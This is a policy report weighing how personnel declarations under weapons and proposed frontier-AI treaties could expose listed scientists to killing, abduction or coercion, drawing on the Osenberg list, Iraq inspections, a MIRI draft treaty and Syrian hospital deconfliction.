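# Security Risks to Scientists Named on Weapons or AI Personnel Lists

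## What personnel declarations are and how they can harm the people on them

A personnel declaration is a statement a state makes under an international agreement about the people working in a field the agreement restricts. Weapons inspectors have asked for such declarations, and some draft agreements on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would monitor individual researchers. A declaration helps inspectors find the people who could build a forbidden weapon or system, but it can also help a foreign government, a violent group or the scientists' own government find them. The added danger depends on what the list contains, who reads it and how much those readers already knew.

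The Osenberg list, a German register of scientists from the Second World War, is an early case of foreign powers using a state's own record. In 1943 the engineer Werner Osenberg became head of the planning office of the Reich Research Council, which was responsible for turning university and state research towards the war. His staff compiled a card index of institutes, scientists and technicians for domestic use. The armed forces had drafted thousands of skilled people, and Osenberg wanted them back in laboratories and arms factories. His office used the index to recall about 5,000 of them from their units and to keep another 10,000 away from the front.

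The register passed to the Allies in the spring of 1945, though accounts differ on how. According to DJangi (2025), in *How Operation Paperclip brought Nazi scientists to the U.S.*, German officials tore up Osenberg's papers as Allied troops advanced and tried to flush them down a toilet at Bonn University. A Polish laboratory technician found the pieces, and British intelligence sent them on to the Americans. Osenberg, whom American troops arrested in April, also handed over a list of 15,000 German scientists, which may have been a second copy of the register. A US Army major, Robert Staver, used the register to make his own list of people to capture and question, with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun at the top. Officials then worked from the 15,000 names to choose recruits for Operation Paperclip, the secret programme that brought more than 1,500 German and other foreign specialists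 to the United States.

Osenberg's staff had done the sorting that a foreign recruiter would otherwise have had to do, picking out people with useful skills and recording only men whom the regime considered politically reliable. But the Allies hardly needed the register for the most prominent scientists. Before the papers turned up in Bonn, when the Allies were preparing their second search mission, into occupied France, the American intelligence officer Horace Calvert already had dossiers on all the top German nuclear scientists, with their workplaces and homes, according to the Nuclear Museum. The comparison is rough, because Calvert's office was looking for up to fifty people in one field and Osenberg's register covered thousands in many. Still, it suggests that a captured list adds the most information about people in the middle ranks, whom no foreign service has yet had a reason to study.

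### Verification, declarations and inspectorates

A personnel declaration is a list that a state hands over as part of verification. The Osenberg list, by contrast, was an internal register that no treaty obliged Germany to show to anyone.

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) focus on catching violations. They assume that one party is trying to hide forbidden work, and they want reliable warning signs that appear before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification more widely, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Under this definition, honest parties can also use verification to show that they have kept their word.

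Verification starts with a declaration, in which a state describes its sites, materials, activities or people. An international inspectorate then checks the declaration against what it can find out for itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Wasil and colleagues note that it uses satellite images to test states' declarations and plan inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), and later its successor UNMOVIC, to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles.

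Inspectors can learn things from people that they cannot learn from examining a building. An agreement that relies on this must define which people a state has to declare, known as the covered personnel, and how much the state must disclose about them. A named declaration identifies each person. A role-level declaration gives posts, skills and headcounts without names. From it, inspectors might learn that a laboratory employs twelve specialists in a certain technique, but they would have to go there to find out who the specialists are.

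### Four kinds of list

Public argument about "lists of scientists" often runs together four documents that differ in author, readership and content.

| Kind of list | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential declaration | The scientists' own state | The inspectorate's staff | Names, posts, employers, periods of work; possibly everyone in the field |
| Names in an inspectorate's report | The inspectorate | Member governments, then the public if someone publishes or leaks the report | A few names, each tied to an activity that the inspectors want explained |
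| Public sanctions list | A government, or the UN Security Council | Banks, border officials and anyone else | Name, aliases, and often date of birth and passport number; the reason for listing |
| Targeting list | An intelligence service or a violent group | Its own members, sometimes allies | Names, workplaces, homes, an estimate of each person's importance |

The confidential declaration is usually the longest and, in theory, has the fewest foreign readers. In 2002, for example, the Security Council gave the inspectors in Iraq a right to the names of everyone who was or had been associated with the country's weapons programmes. Nobody outside the inspectorate is supposed to see the declaration, so its secrecy depends on the inspectorate's staff and computers.

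An inspectorate's report is shorter than a personnel declaration and names people more selectively. Inspectors name someone when they want the state to explain what that person did or to make them available for questions. Even a reader who knows nothing else about the programme can learn from the report that the person matters.

A sanctions list works by publicly identifying the people on it. Banks cannot freeze an account, and border officials cannot turn a traveller away, unless they know exactly who the person is. A government that lists a scientist therefore identifies them deliberately, and publishes enough detail to distinguish them from others with the same name.

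A targeting list is one its owner uses to choose people to kill, abduct or attack. Intelligence services also keep similar files to question or recruit people, and most of the wartime examples are of this milder kind. They include Calvert's dossiers and "Experts on Atomic Fission", a document from the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. The Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025) reproduces the document and tentatively dates it to late 1945. (The compilation makes a disputed case about German wartime weapons, but the document comes from the US National Archives.) According to its opening line, the document gives the scientists' names, approximate locations, fields of interest and relative importance. A ranking saves an attacker more work than a name does, and a declaration that lists each person's name, post and skills comes close to providing such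 a ranking.

Information can pass from one list to another, as it did when Staver made his selection from Osenberg's index. Lists also outlast their original purpose. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency, which ran Paperclip, compiled personnel dossiers on the recruits and closed in 1962. The National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)* now catalogues 186 boxes of those dossiers for researchers. Under laws on the disclosure of war crimes records, the archivists released whole files where they could, and they warn that the papers may mention victims, investigators and people with no connection to any crime. By then, time had removed most of the danger. Scientists named in mid-career would not have that protection if a declaration became public within a few years.

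Because one scientist can appear on all four kinds of list, no one can tell from an attack alone which list, if any, the attacker used. This difficulty is central to the dispute over the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, in which Iran has accused international inspectors of passing on names.

### The harms, and who could inflict them

A foreign state can do the widest range of harm. It may kill a scientist to remove their knowledge from a rival's programme and to frighten colleagues. Or it may want the knowledge for itself, which gives it a reason to keep the scientist alive.

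On 22 October 1946, Soviet troops and security police abducted more than 2,200 German specialists in a single operation and took them by rail to the Soviet Union with their families, more than 6,000 people in all. The Americans had also moved specialists, using less force but giving them little choice. In June 1945, before Soviet forces took over Saxony and Thuringia, the US military government ordered specialists there to report at noon the next day with their families and whatever they could carry. By 1947 this evacuation had moved an estimated 1,800 technicians and scientists and 3,700 relatives. Relatives outnumbered specialists in both operations, so a declaration that names only scientists also exposes their families.

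Recruitment is harder to classify as a harm. Operation Paperclip offered scientists contracts, and most of those who came to the United States became citizens. Such an offer could be welcome to someone in an occupied country with no laboratory to return to. In recruitment by blackmail, however, a foreign service looks for a debt, a secret or a vulnerable relative and uses it to force the scientist to work for it. A bare list of names does not contain such material, but it narrows the search to the people whose secrets are worth finding. More detailed files may already contain it. According to the historian Brian Crim, quoted by DJangi, the name Paperclip came from officials clipping the files of the scientists they wanted, as a signal to investigators to look only briefly at their records. Most of the candidates had belonged to the Nazi Party or related organisations. The officials chose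 to help these scientists, but someone else with the same files could have used them as a threat.

Travel bans do less damage but follow almost automatically from listing. A sanctioned scientist may be unable to attend a conference, take a post abroad or use a foreign bank. The home state can also ban travel by withholding a passport, and it has more reason to do so once foreigners have shown interest in the scientist.

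The home state is the attacker people most easily overlook, because it wrote the declaration and already knows its scientists. It learns from the process which of them the inspectors want to see. It can then coerce those scientists, as a foreign state might, by putting pressure on them or their families. It can threaten a relative's job or liberty before an interview, or send a minder, a government official who sits in and hears every answer. The main case is Iraq's pressure on scientists whom UN inspectors wanted to question. Keeping the list secret from the outside world would not have protected those scientists, because the danger came from the state that supplied their names.

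A complete, official list could help a small violent group much more than it would help a state, particularly if it includes people with no public profile. A foreign intelligence service can build its own dossiers, as Calvert did, and a leaked declaration may tell it little about the leading figures. A small group that hates a technology, or wants the publicity of an attack, may have only public sources.

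Someone who steals the list may not want to harm any scientist. But a hacker who breaks into an inspectorate's computers, or an employee who copies a file, can sell or publish the list, and other attackers can then read it. The home state can change passwords or move equipment after a leak, but it cannot make the names secret again, and the scientists can still be identified by their names, faces and families.

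These risks are a form of the transparency-security tradeoff, in which information that proves compliance can also help an enemy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board applies the term to computers, since a state that reveals their location or capacity may also reveal other strategic secrets. It suggests technical solutions, such as hardware that lets two parties run an agreed test on a model without either seeing the other's private data. People are harder to protect this way, because a test result can be useful to an inspector without revealing the model, but an inspector who wants to interview a scientist must at some point learn who the scientist is.

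### The position in AI

As of October 2026, personnel lists for AI exist only in proposals. No international agreement in force requires a state to declare the people who build frontier systems, and much of the writing on verification is about other subjects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists five things that could be verified, none of which is personnel: computing capacity, adherence to declared protocols, the use of data, the location of systems and their application in particular industries. The Board also describes a possible licensing system that would show where and by whom frontier models are being trained, but it would register AI developers, which in practice means companies and other organisations.

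Wasil and colleagues give individual employees a more central role. They set out ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, none of which is a register of staff. One method is inspecting AI developers through interviews, document audits and code reviews. Another is whistleblowing, though they warn that a determined government could physically or digitally stop employees from contacting the verifying authority. Their possible solution is regular in-person conversation, for instance through semi-structured interviews. Inspectors would need to know who the employees were to do this on a fixed schedule, so the proposal creates a demand for names even though it does not ask for a list.

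An agreement could reduce the danger in three ways and still give inspectors something to check. It can require states to declare only the people whose work bears directly on the restricted activity. It can ask for roles instead of names, so that inspectors learn which posts and skills exist and request a name only when they need one. Or it can require names but keep them confidential, for example in a sealed list that the parties open one entry at a time, with a cryptographic commitment made in advance so that nobody can alter the list.

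## The case for naming scientists to inspectors

Each of those three changes would make a list less useful to an attacker, but would also deprive inspectors of some information. People who favour naming scientists think inspectors need that information because an AI agreement has to catch research into better algorithms as well as secret data centres. A data centre needs buildings, electricity and thousands of specialised chips, while algorithm research can start with far less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation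 that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task.

Better algorithms also weaken limits on chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with roughly one-eightieth of the computation, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters. Monitoring researchers would then be one of the few options left.

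### What inspectors can do with names

Inspectors who have names can choose whom to interview instead of depending on the people the host state produces. The right to question staff is already well established. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the IAEA has wide authority to interview people in a state's nuclear programme under agreements called Additional Protocols, and Scher points to a similar right in the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2002 the Security Council went further and demanded that Iraq provide the names as well.

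Names also help inspectors notice when experts disappear. Suppose a state declares forty specialists in training methods, and over the next year six of them leave their employers, stop publishing and cannot be reached. They may have retired or changed careers, but because all six have the same skill, inspectors have a reason to ask where they went. A declaration that listed only roles would still show forty posts if the state had hired replacements.

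The third use is comparing accounts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for interviews because large groups struggle to keep secrets. People who had worked on a forbidden project could agree on a false story, but they might struggle to tell it convincingly, and inconsistencies could expose the lie. To look for inconsistencies, inspectors need to know who worked with whom.

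Interviews could expose attempts to defeat the technical checks as well as the forbidden research itself, because cheating on those checks also requires people. To fool monitoring devices built into chips, a state might have to design a flaw into the hardware, tamper with the chips or slip an altered design into a factory. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the software requires approvals and testers look for anomalies.

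Regular interviews also give whistleblowers a chance to speak, which is why Wasil and colleagues suggested them. Baker and colleagues add that staff could see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the inspectors, so they could recognise a false claim. If inspectors talk to everyone on the list in turn, a meeting does not single anyone out. This is an argument for a long list and against trying to protect scientists by covering fewer of them.

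It is uncertain how many violations these measures would catch. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of interviews is unclear because it depends on how well accomplices lie, and they warn that a violator could confine the work to a small group of vetted and closely watched people. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, but that rating concerns how soon inspectors could start and gives little indication of how often they would succeed.

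### Article IX of the draft treaty

The draft agreement by Scher and three colleagues, all at MIRI, puts these ideas into treaty language. It would cap the scale of AI training and ban research that materially advances towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing Executive Council.

Article IX covers verification of the research ban. It first requires each state to have a domestic agency that maintains "awareness of and relationships with" researchers in fields close to the restricted ones, explains the rules to them and penalises violations. An agency that did this well would end up with a list of names, although the article does not require one.

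Under the article's proposal, a coalition body called the Research Controls division would add international checks. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in adjacent areas, and each researcher's home state could oversee the interviews "to ensure no misconduct". The division could also monitor these people's employment status. The two countries could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

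Another version of *Article IX* appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. In that version, an international agency conducts the interviews, and the monitoring extends to researchers' "whereabouts". This addition makes a big difference to safety. Employment may change every few years, but anyone who reads a record of whereabouts learns where to find a person now.

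The employment monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose has a precedent that benefited the scientists. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, tried to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work so that they would not help other countries build weapons. An organisation has to know who scientists are to offer them work, so AI researchers who lost their jobs under a ban might want to be on a similar list.

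Under the article's confidentiality clause, reports to the Executive Council should keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible" to protect individuals and states. But Article X requires the coalition's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, including declarations and registers. The authors think the two rivals would insist on checking compliance for themselves. Under this rule, the names of, say, British or Indian researchers would go to both governments even if the reports to the Council left them out.

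Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse the tracking of researchers, but they answer that superintelligence in private hands would concentrate far more power, perhaps in one to ten people. Readers who think superintelligence is unlikely will find it hard to accept this as a reason to track thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

### Asking scientists to declare themselves

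Scher's June 2026 paper starts from the draft agreement and lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on research. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at organisations and people already known to the inspectors, and five at the use of chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading.

Scher thinks an agreement would probably require high-risk organisations and individuals to declare themselves to the verification authorities. He counts people as high-risk if they are relatively likely to do important restricted research, for instance because their lawful work resembles it or because they have the expertise and resources. States normally make personnel declarations, but a register of people who had declared themselves would hold much the same information.

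Researchers who declared themselves to inspectors would come under considerable supervision. Inspectors might oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices, review research plans in advance and check results before publication. In the strictest version, researchers would work in secured rooms without their own phones or computers.

Scher informally ranks the methods by their benefits and drawbacks, and interviews come fourth among the eight for covert projects. Whistleblowers come first, followed by intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets, which can include intercepting communications and talking to people close to a researcher. A register of scientists would help with this intelligence gathering, but it would then also be a tool of the intelligence services. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks, such as an AI system that reads a laboratory's code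 and reports only possible violations.

Scher also suggests research into lie detection as extra screening for researchers and officials, though he acknowledges that polygraphs are not known to be reliable. Baker and colleagues agree that a dependable lie detector would strengthen interviews, but they decline to recommend developing one because it could be abused. Scher warns more broadly that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use the methods in his catalogue for political repression and excessive surveillance.

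### How many people there are to track

Tracking individuals looks feasible because few people can do frontier research. Scher and colleagues give several estimates, and each counts a different group.

| Group | Estimate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People who could be trusted with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model | Under 150 | David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI (artificial general intelligence) research lab, in a 2025 interview |
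| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Scher and colleagues, who describe it as a common belief and cite Luan |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Scher and colleagues, from published lists of contributors |
| Attendees at top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Scher and colleagues, who show no calculation |

The figure of 5,000 has the clearest basis. The authors added up the contributors named for six models or model families, among them GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. They then nearly doubled the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail.

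Contributor lists are a rough guide to who could report a violation. For the Llama 3 paper, Scher and colleagues count 559 authors, while Baker and colleagues, who leave out external collaborators, count 529 contributors, including 222 "core" ones. Companies define these categories differently, and the lists probably omit many people who could report a violation, such as the staff who build and maintain data centres.

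Luan's number is one executive's opinion about whom he would trust to lead an expensive project. A treaty would also have to consider people who could do useful work under such a leader, or who might make progress with a cheaper method. Scher's overall estimate is tens of thousands of people. The pool would grow again if the rules also covered chip makers. The main hardware companies employ about a million people, though only a few thousand of them may be crucial researchers.

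The case for tracking is easiest to make for the smallest group, and how many people to track is a separate choice. But a list of the 150 people a company would trust with its largest project would also be the most useful to an attacker, while a list of 70,000 conference attendees would reveal little about any of them.

### Who gets protection

Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA's safeguards would protect an informant from government retaliation. Article X of their draft would ban retaliation, from dismissal to imprisonment and violence, and would cancel any contract that forbids a protected disclosure. Whistleblowers and their families would receive asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents guaranteeing safe conduct, and help with secure transit.

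Officials could reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. An unauthorised disclosure would violate the treaty, and the Executive Council could subject the responsible state to extra monitoring, demand that it give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions against it. The United States and China would be the Council's first two members, so if either government leaked a name, it would help judge its own case.

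The protection covers people who in good faith provide credible information about a violation or another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. It also covers relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of the disclosure. It does not cover scientists merely for being on the list, for truthfully telling an inspector that nothing is wrong, or for being threatened by a foreign service that found their names in a leaked file.

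The interviews could be safer or more dangerous depending on who is in the room. Scher and Thiergart want them held in neutral locations with safety guarantees. Article IX lets the home state oversee them, which may protect a researcher from bullying by foreign officials but would also allow a minder to hear every answer.

### The list of hospitals in Syria

Supporters of naming might hope that an official list would itself protect the people on it, since nobody who harmed them could claim not to have known who they were. The UN tried something similar with buildings in Syria. From 2014 its humanitarian office, OCHA, collected the coordinates of hospitals and other relief sites from organisations that chose to take part, and passed them to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition so that their forces would avoid those sites. OCHA did not give the coordinates to the Syrian government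 directly, but expected Russia, Syria's ally, to share them.

The Century Foundation, an American think tank, reported in June 2019 that twelve organisations running sixty clinics in rebel-held territory had joined the list the year before. They expected attacks to continue, but hoped that the list would deter some of them and improve reporting. A government offensive began in the spring of 2019. By early June, an official of the Syrian American Medical Society, which ran several of the clinics, had counted ten attacks, nine of them from the air, on nine listed sites. Mark Lowcock, the head of OCHA, asked the Security Council why a hospital would give its location if attackers were using that information to aim.

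A UN Board of Inquiry later examined seven incidents, and the UN published a summary of its findings in April 2020. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reproduces parts of the summary. In three cases OCHA had sent accurate coordinates to Russia alone. The Board found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out two of those attacks, and "plausible" that they were responsible for the third, but lacked the evidence for a conclusive finding. It could not establish whether the Syrian government had received the coordinates. In a fourth case, armed opposition groups or jihadists had probably shelled a listed refugee camp, killing eleven people. The Board saw no sign that the coordinates had reached the opposition groups.

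None of the findings that Hamza reproduces shows that an attacker used the list to choose a target. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group linked to the opposition, found that six of 24 medical facilities hit in the first month had shared their coordinates, so the attackers had found most of the others without the list. *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, published in Asharq Al-Awsat, cites a New York Times count in which 27 of 182 listed sites were damaged. We can't tell from these figures whether listing put clinics in more danger without knowing how often comparable unlisted clinics were hit.

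The evidence does show that listing failed to stop the attacks. OCHA ran a similar system in Yemen, and Lowcock thought it had largely spared the aid operation from accidental harm. A list can prevent accidents by correcting an attacker's mistake, but someone who sets out to kill a scientist has made no such mistake and may find the name they need on the list.

A list can still help to assign blame afterwards. The Century Foundation observed that Russia could hardly call it an accident when a bomb hit a hospital whose coordinates it held. But Russia and Syria denied the attacks, and Russia later left the arrangement, according to EA WorldView. The Board recommended letting organisations withhold their information from a particular party for security reasons. Article X of the draft treaty does not let scientists withhold theirs from the United States or China.

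### When AI systems do the research

A list of researchers is less useful if AI systems do more of the research, because it could miss much of the activity it was meant to track. Scher notes that the leading companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. People are still important to that work, but he expects the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. He thinks AI systems would probably be doing a large share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect.

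Scher argues that this shift "cuts in both directions" for inspectors. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, especially if they can run on ordinary computers. But closely monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. He would put more effort into checking what chips are doing, and would try to prevent the development and spread of models that can do AI research. By his account, a project now needs both experts and computing power, but once AI is good enough at research, it will need only computing power. Watching the experts would then no longer reveal the project.

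Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, as leaders of organisations, builders and maintainers of data centres, and overseers of AI systems. Inspectors could still interview them. But a smaller team can keep a secret more easily, which weakens the argument that relies on large groups leaking. Leaders of AI companies are already public figures, so inspectors would learn little from a declaration of their names. The technicians are less well known, but many would know only that the machines were running, not what research they were doing.

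## The case against naming scientists to inspectors

Critics of named declarations argue that the details that make a list useful to inspectors also endanger the scientists on it. If inspectors can use the list to identify the forty people whose disappearance would matter, so can anyone who wants to kill or recruit them. Supporters mostly treat this danger as a side effect that safeguards can reduce.

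### The two tests an agreement must pass

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) make the general form of this argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often agree on limits that would leave both better off, but they seldom do. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain this, because a state could give its rival enough access to make cheating obvious. But the rival would also learn other things from that access. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

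An agreement therefore has to pass two tests. Monitoring must make it likely enough that the other side will discover cheating (the transparency requirement), and it must not give that side too large a military advantage (the security requirement). Coe and Vaynman build a model in which one state might arm in secret and a rival might monitor it. For a deal without inspections, and leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first test comes down to this inequality:

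(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, which reveals it to everyone, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a round that fails. Together they give the total chance of exposure. S is the most the state can lose if the deal collapses, G is its gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The state keeps the deal if its expected loss from exposure at least equals its expected gain from cheating.

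Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But they can also weaken the inspected state in a war or an arms race, and its rival may then do better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. A personnel declaration is monitoring in Coe and Vaynman's sense, which includes a state's own reports. They note that readers may infer things from a report that the state did not mean to disclose.

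An invented example shows how a personnel list can fail the second test. Country B has 200 specialists who could do forbidden work, and most of them also build its lawful air defences. Country A's spies have identified 60 of them. A will sign only if it has at least a 50% chance of exposing a secret project. B's defences could survive if A knew the identities of 100 specialists, but if A knew more than that, it could kill or recruit enough of them to cripple the defence work.

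| Whom B declares | A's chance of exposing a secret project | Specialists A can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 60 |
| The 60 whom A already knows | 30% | 60 |
| 120, including those 60 | 45% | 120 |
| All 200 | 60% | 200 |

The full list gives A enough warning but exposes B to attack. The list of 60 is safe for B but gives A too little warning, and the list of 120 has both problems. No list in the table works for both countries, so they sign nothing, even if B never meant to cheat.

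Security here means the military balance between two states, not the safety of the people on the list. In the example, B would remain secure after losing ten specialists, so an agreement could pass both tests and still get ten people killed. The model also leaves out harm that B does to its own scientists, because threatening them before an interview does not weaken B in the way the security requirement measures.

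Coe and Vaynman support their theory with three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to ensure that Germany stayed militarily inferior. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the construction of the largest warships, which each side could count by espionage. The Cold War superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could also monitor without the other's help. In the third case, Iraq, Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use inspections to help overthrow him.

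None of these disputes was mainly about a list of people, so applying the theory to scientists is an extrapolation. The warship case suggests that agreement would be harder to reach for scientists. A spy can count battleships in a dockyard, but a specialist in training methods looks like any other office worker. The tradeoff may also not be the only thing that decides what rivals accept. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

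### Monitoring people or monitoring chips

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) is the fullest application of the tradeoff to AI personnel. Its 27 authors include Scher, who has also written much of the case for monitoring researchers, though the report warns that no author necessarily agrees with every claim. It concludes that states could reach a workable balance between openness and security in most of the agreements it examines. It is far more doubtful about monitoring people, and considers it probably infeasible to monitor everyone relevant.

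Reporting the locations of key people is one of the problems. It helps the other side check that those people are doing permitted work, but Harack and colleagues warn that even a home or workplace address may matter to national security if the person has an important role. The version of Article IX that would track researchers' whereabouts would collect this kind of information. They expect location data to worry armed forces much more than businesses, so the problem may be less serious for an agreement on AI, since many frontier researchers work for companies. But even if a government does not regard an engineer's home address as a military secret, the address would still be useful to someone who wanted to kill the engineer.

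Closer monitoring also creates more information to steal. Harack and colleagues consider a speculative scheme in which AI systems watch key staff and judge whether their work complies with the agreement. Such a system would need complete access to sensitive activities and would be "an extraordinarily valuable target for cyberattacks and espionage". They doubt that states would ever accept it. Scher's proposal for monitoring software on researchers' work devices would gather less, but anyone who broke into it could learn who each person was and what they were working on.

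Checking a list of scientists does not reveal whether anyone is missing from it. Inspectors could confirm all 200 entries on a list while a 201st scientist works in secret. A state can show inspectors what a particular team does, but it has great difficulty showing that no other team exists. Harack and colleagues call this the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims. It applies even to the most intrusive monitoring, because a state could have its declared scientists watched all day and still have others whom it never declared.

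This objection is weaker than it looks. Elsewhere, the same report recommends building agreements around declarations because inspectors then need only find a discrepancy. If they find an undeclared specialist in a secret laboratory, the omission is itself evidence. Nobody can prove a list complete, but a state that leaves people off risks discovery whenever one of them publishes, travels or talks. This reply works best if the agreement defines precisely which personnel it covers. Otherwise, the state can say it thought the missing person's work fell outside the agreement.

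Harack and colleagues doubt that interviews would catch a determined state, for much the same reasons as Baker and colleagues. They expect interviews to work reasonably well only when little is at stake, since nobody will go to great lengths to cheat. They imagine a whistleblowing scheme in which each person in a chosen group regularly visits a secure neutral building and sends a single yes-or-no signal. The scheme pools the answers before either side sees them and gives away almost nothing else. The state could still hide the project from everyone in the group or threaten their families. Someone would also have to know who belonged to the group, so even this scheme needs a list.

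For these reasons the authors would rather monitor computing hardware. Chips are physical objects, and the most advanced ones depend on a few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. If inspectors know roughly how many chips exist, each one they account for reduces the number that could be running a secret project. Experts can't be tracked this way, because universities can train more of them and an expert can quickly teach a colleague. The authors concede that secret chip production would make the count wrong, though a country can't use the money and engineers it puts into declared factories for hidden ones.

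Inspecting chips can also expose less than naming people. Military planners want to hide the locations of both from rivals, but specialised hardware could let inspectors check what a chip had computed without learning its location or seeing the data. Harack and colleagues also suggest cryptographic escrow, which lets a state commit to information now and reveal it later. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Harack and colleagues count it among the works that judged AI verification politically infeasible, but respond that it left out privacy-preserving methods.

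Monitoring hardware, however, suits limits on large data centres much better than a ban on research. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that controlling algorithms would require controls on personnel. Counting chips would also miss the small clusters that worry Scher. Much of the checking equipment does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years of intense effort.

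Still, hardware checks could make a shorter list sufficient. In the example above, the safe list of 60 gave A a 30% chance of exposing a secret project. If independent chip inspections had a 40% chance of exposing it, the combined chance would be 58%, and B would not have to name anyone A did not already know.

### North Korea's refusal to list its nuclear sites

North Korea appears to have refused to declare its nuclear sites in 2018 to protect possible targets, though the evidence about its motive is second-hand. After Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore that June, the United States pressed for an account of the North's nuclear programme. In October, Kim rejected a request from Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, for a list of sites and weapons, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea playing hardball with nuclear weapons list*.

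Moon Chung-in, an adviser to the South Korean president, visited Pyongyang in September and spoke about the trip at a forum in Seoul the following month. He said a senior North Korean official, whom he did not name, had told him that the country could not present a list "due to hostility from the U.S." SGGP's *N. Korea unwilling to provide nuclear list due to U.S. hostility* reported his remarks, citing the Yonhap news agency. Moon agreed with the North that a declaration ending the Korean War should come first. The official's quoted words do not mention targets.

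The phrase "targeting list" comes from American analysts. A month before the refusal, Davenport (2018) wrote in *U.S., North Korea at Odds Over Talks* that Pyongyang "may fear" handing one over, given that members of the Trump administration had talked loosely of preventive strikes. That November, Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford nuclear scientist who had toured the North's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon, argued in *Why insisting on a North Korean nuclear declaration up front is a big mistake* that a complete account would "in Kim's view, likely" be too risky because US military planners could use it to choose targets. Both were making a reasonable inference about Kim's reasons, and "hostility" may have been a diplomatic way of saying the same thing, but no North Korean is on record giving this explanation.

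The US position on when it needed a list also shifted. In November 2018, Vice-President Mike Pence told NBC News that Washington would not insist on one before a second summit (Political Wire, 2018). By late January, the Americans wanted a list during the summit, according to a South Korean official quoted in Kim Yoo-chul's *US wants full list of NK uranium enrichment facilities* (2019). Days later, Kim Yoo-chul's *NK promises to destroy all uranium enrichment facilities* (2019) cited a speech by the US envoy Stephen Biegun and reported that the North had agreed to hand over a list of its enrichment sites. The Hanoi summit that February ended without an agreement.

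Kim may have had other reasons to refuse. He could trade a list for an end-of-war declaration or sanctions relief, and a full one might have exposed sites he meant to keep. North Korea's state news agency had dismissed talk of secret facilities as "a fiction", so naming any would have been awkward. An honest state that fears attack and a dishonest one with something to hide will both refuse, and both can cite security. Hecker therefore thought that Kim's unwillingness to make an early declaration revealed little about whether he would ever disarm.

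The Americans wanted to know about sites, materials and weapons, so the case is only an analogy for naming scientists. It is most useful for understanding which disclosures a state finds hard. In 2008, North Korea handed over 18,000 pages of operating records from the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, a site foreign governments already knew about. Hecker wrote that outsiders knew nothing about where the North designed and built its weapons. Declaring those places would have given the most new information to inspectors, and also to anyone planning to bomb them. He suggested starting with Yongbyon and declaring the rest in phases.

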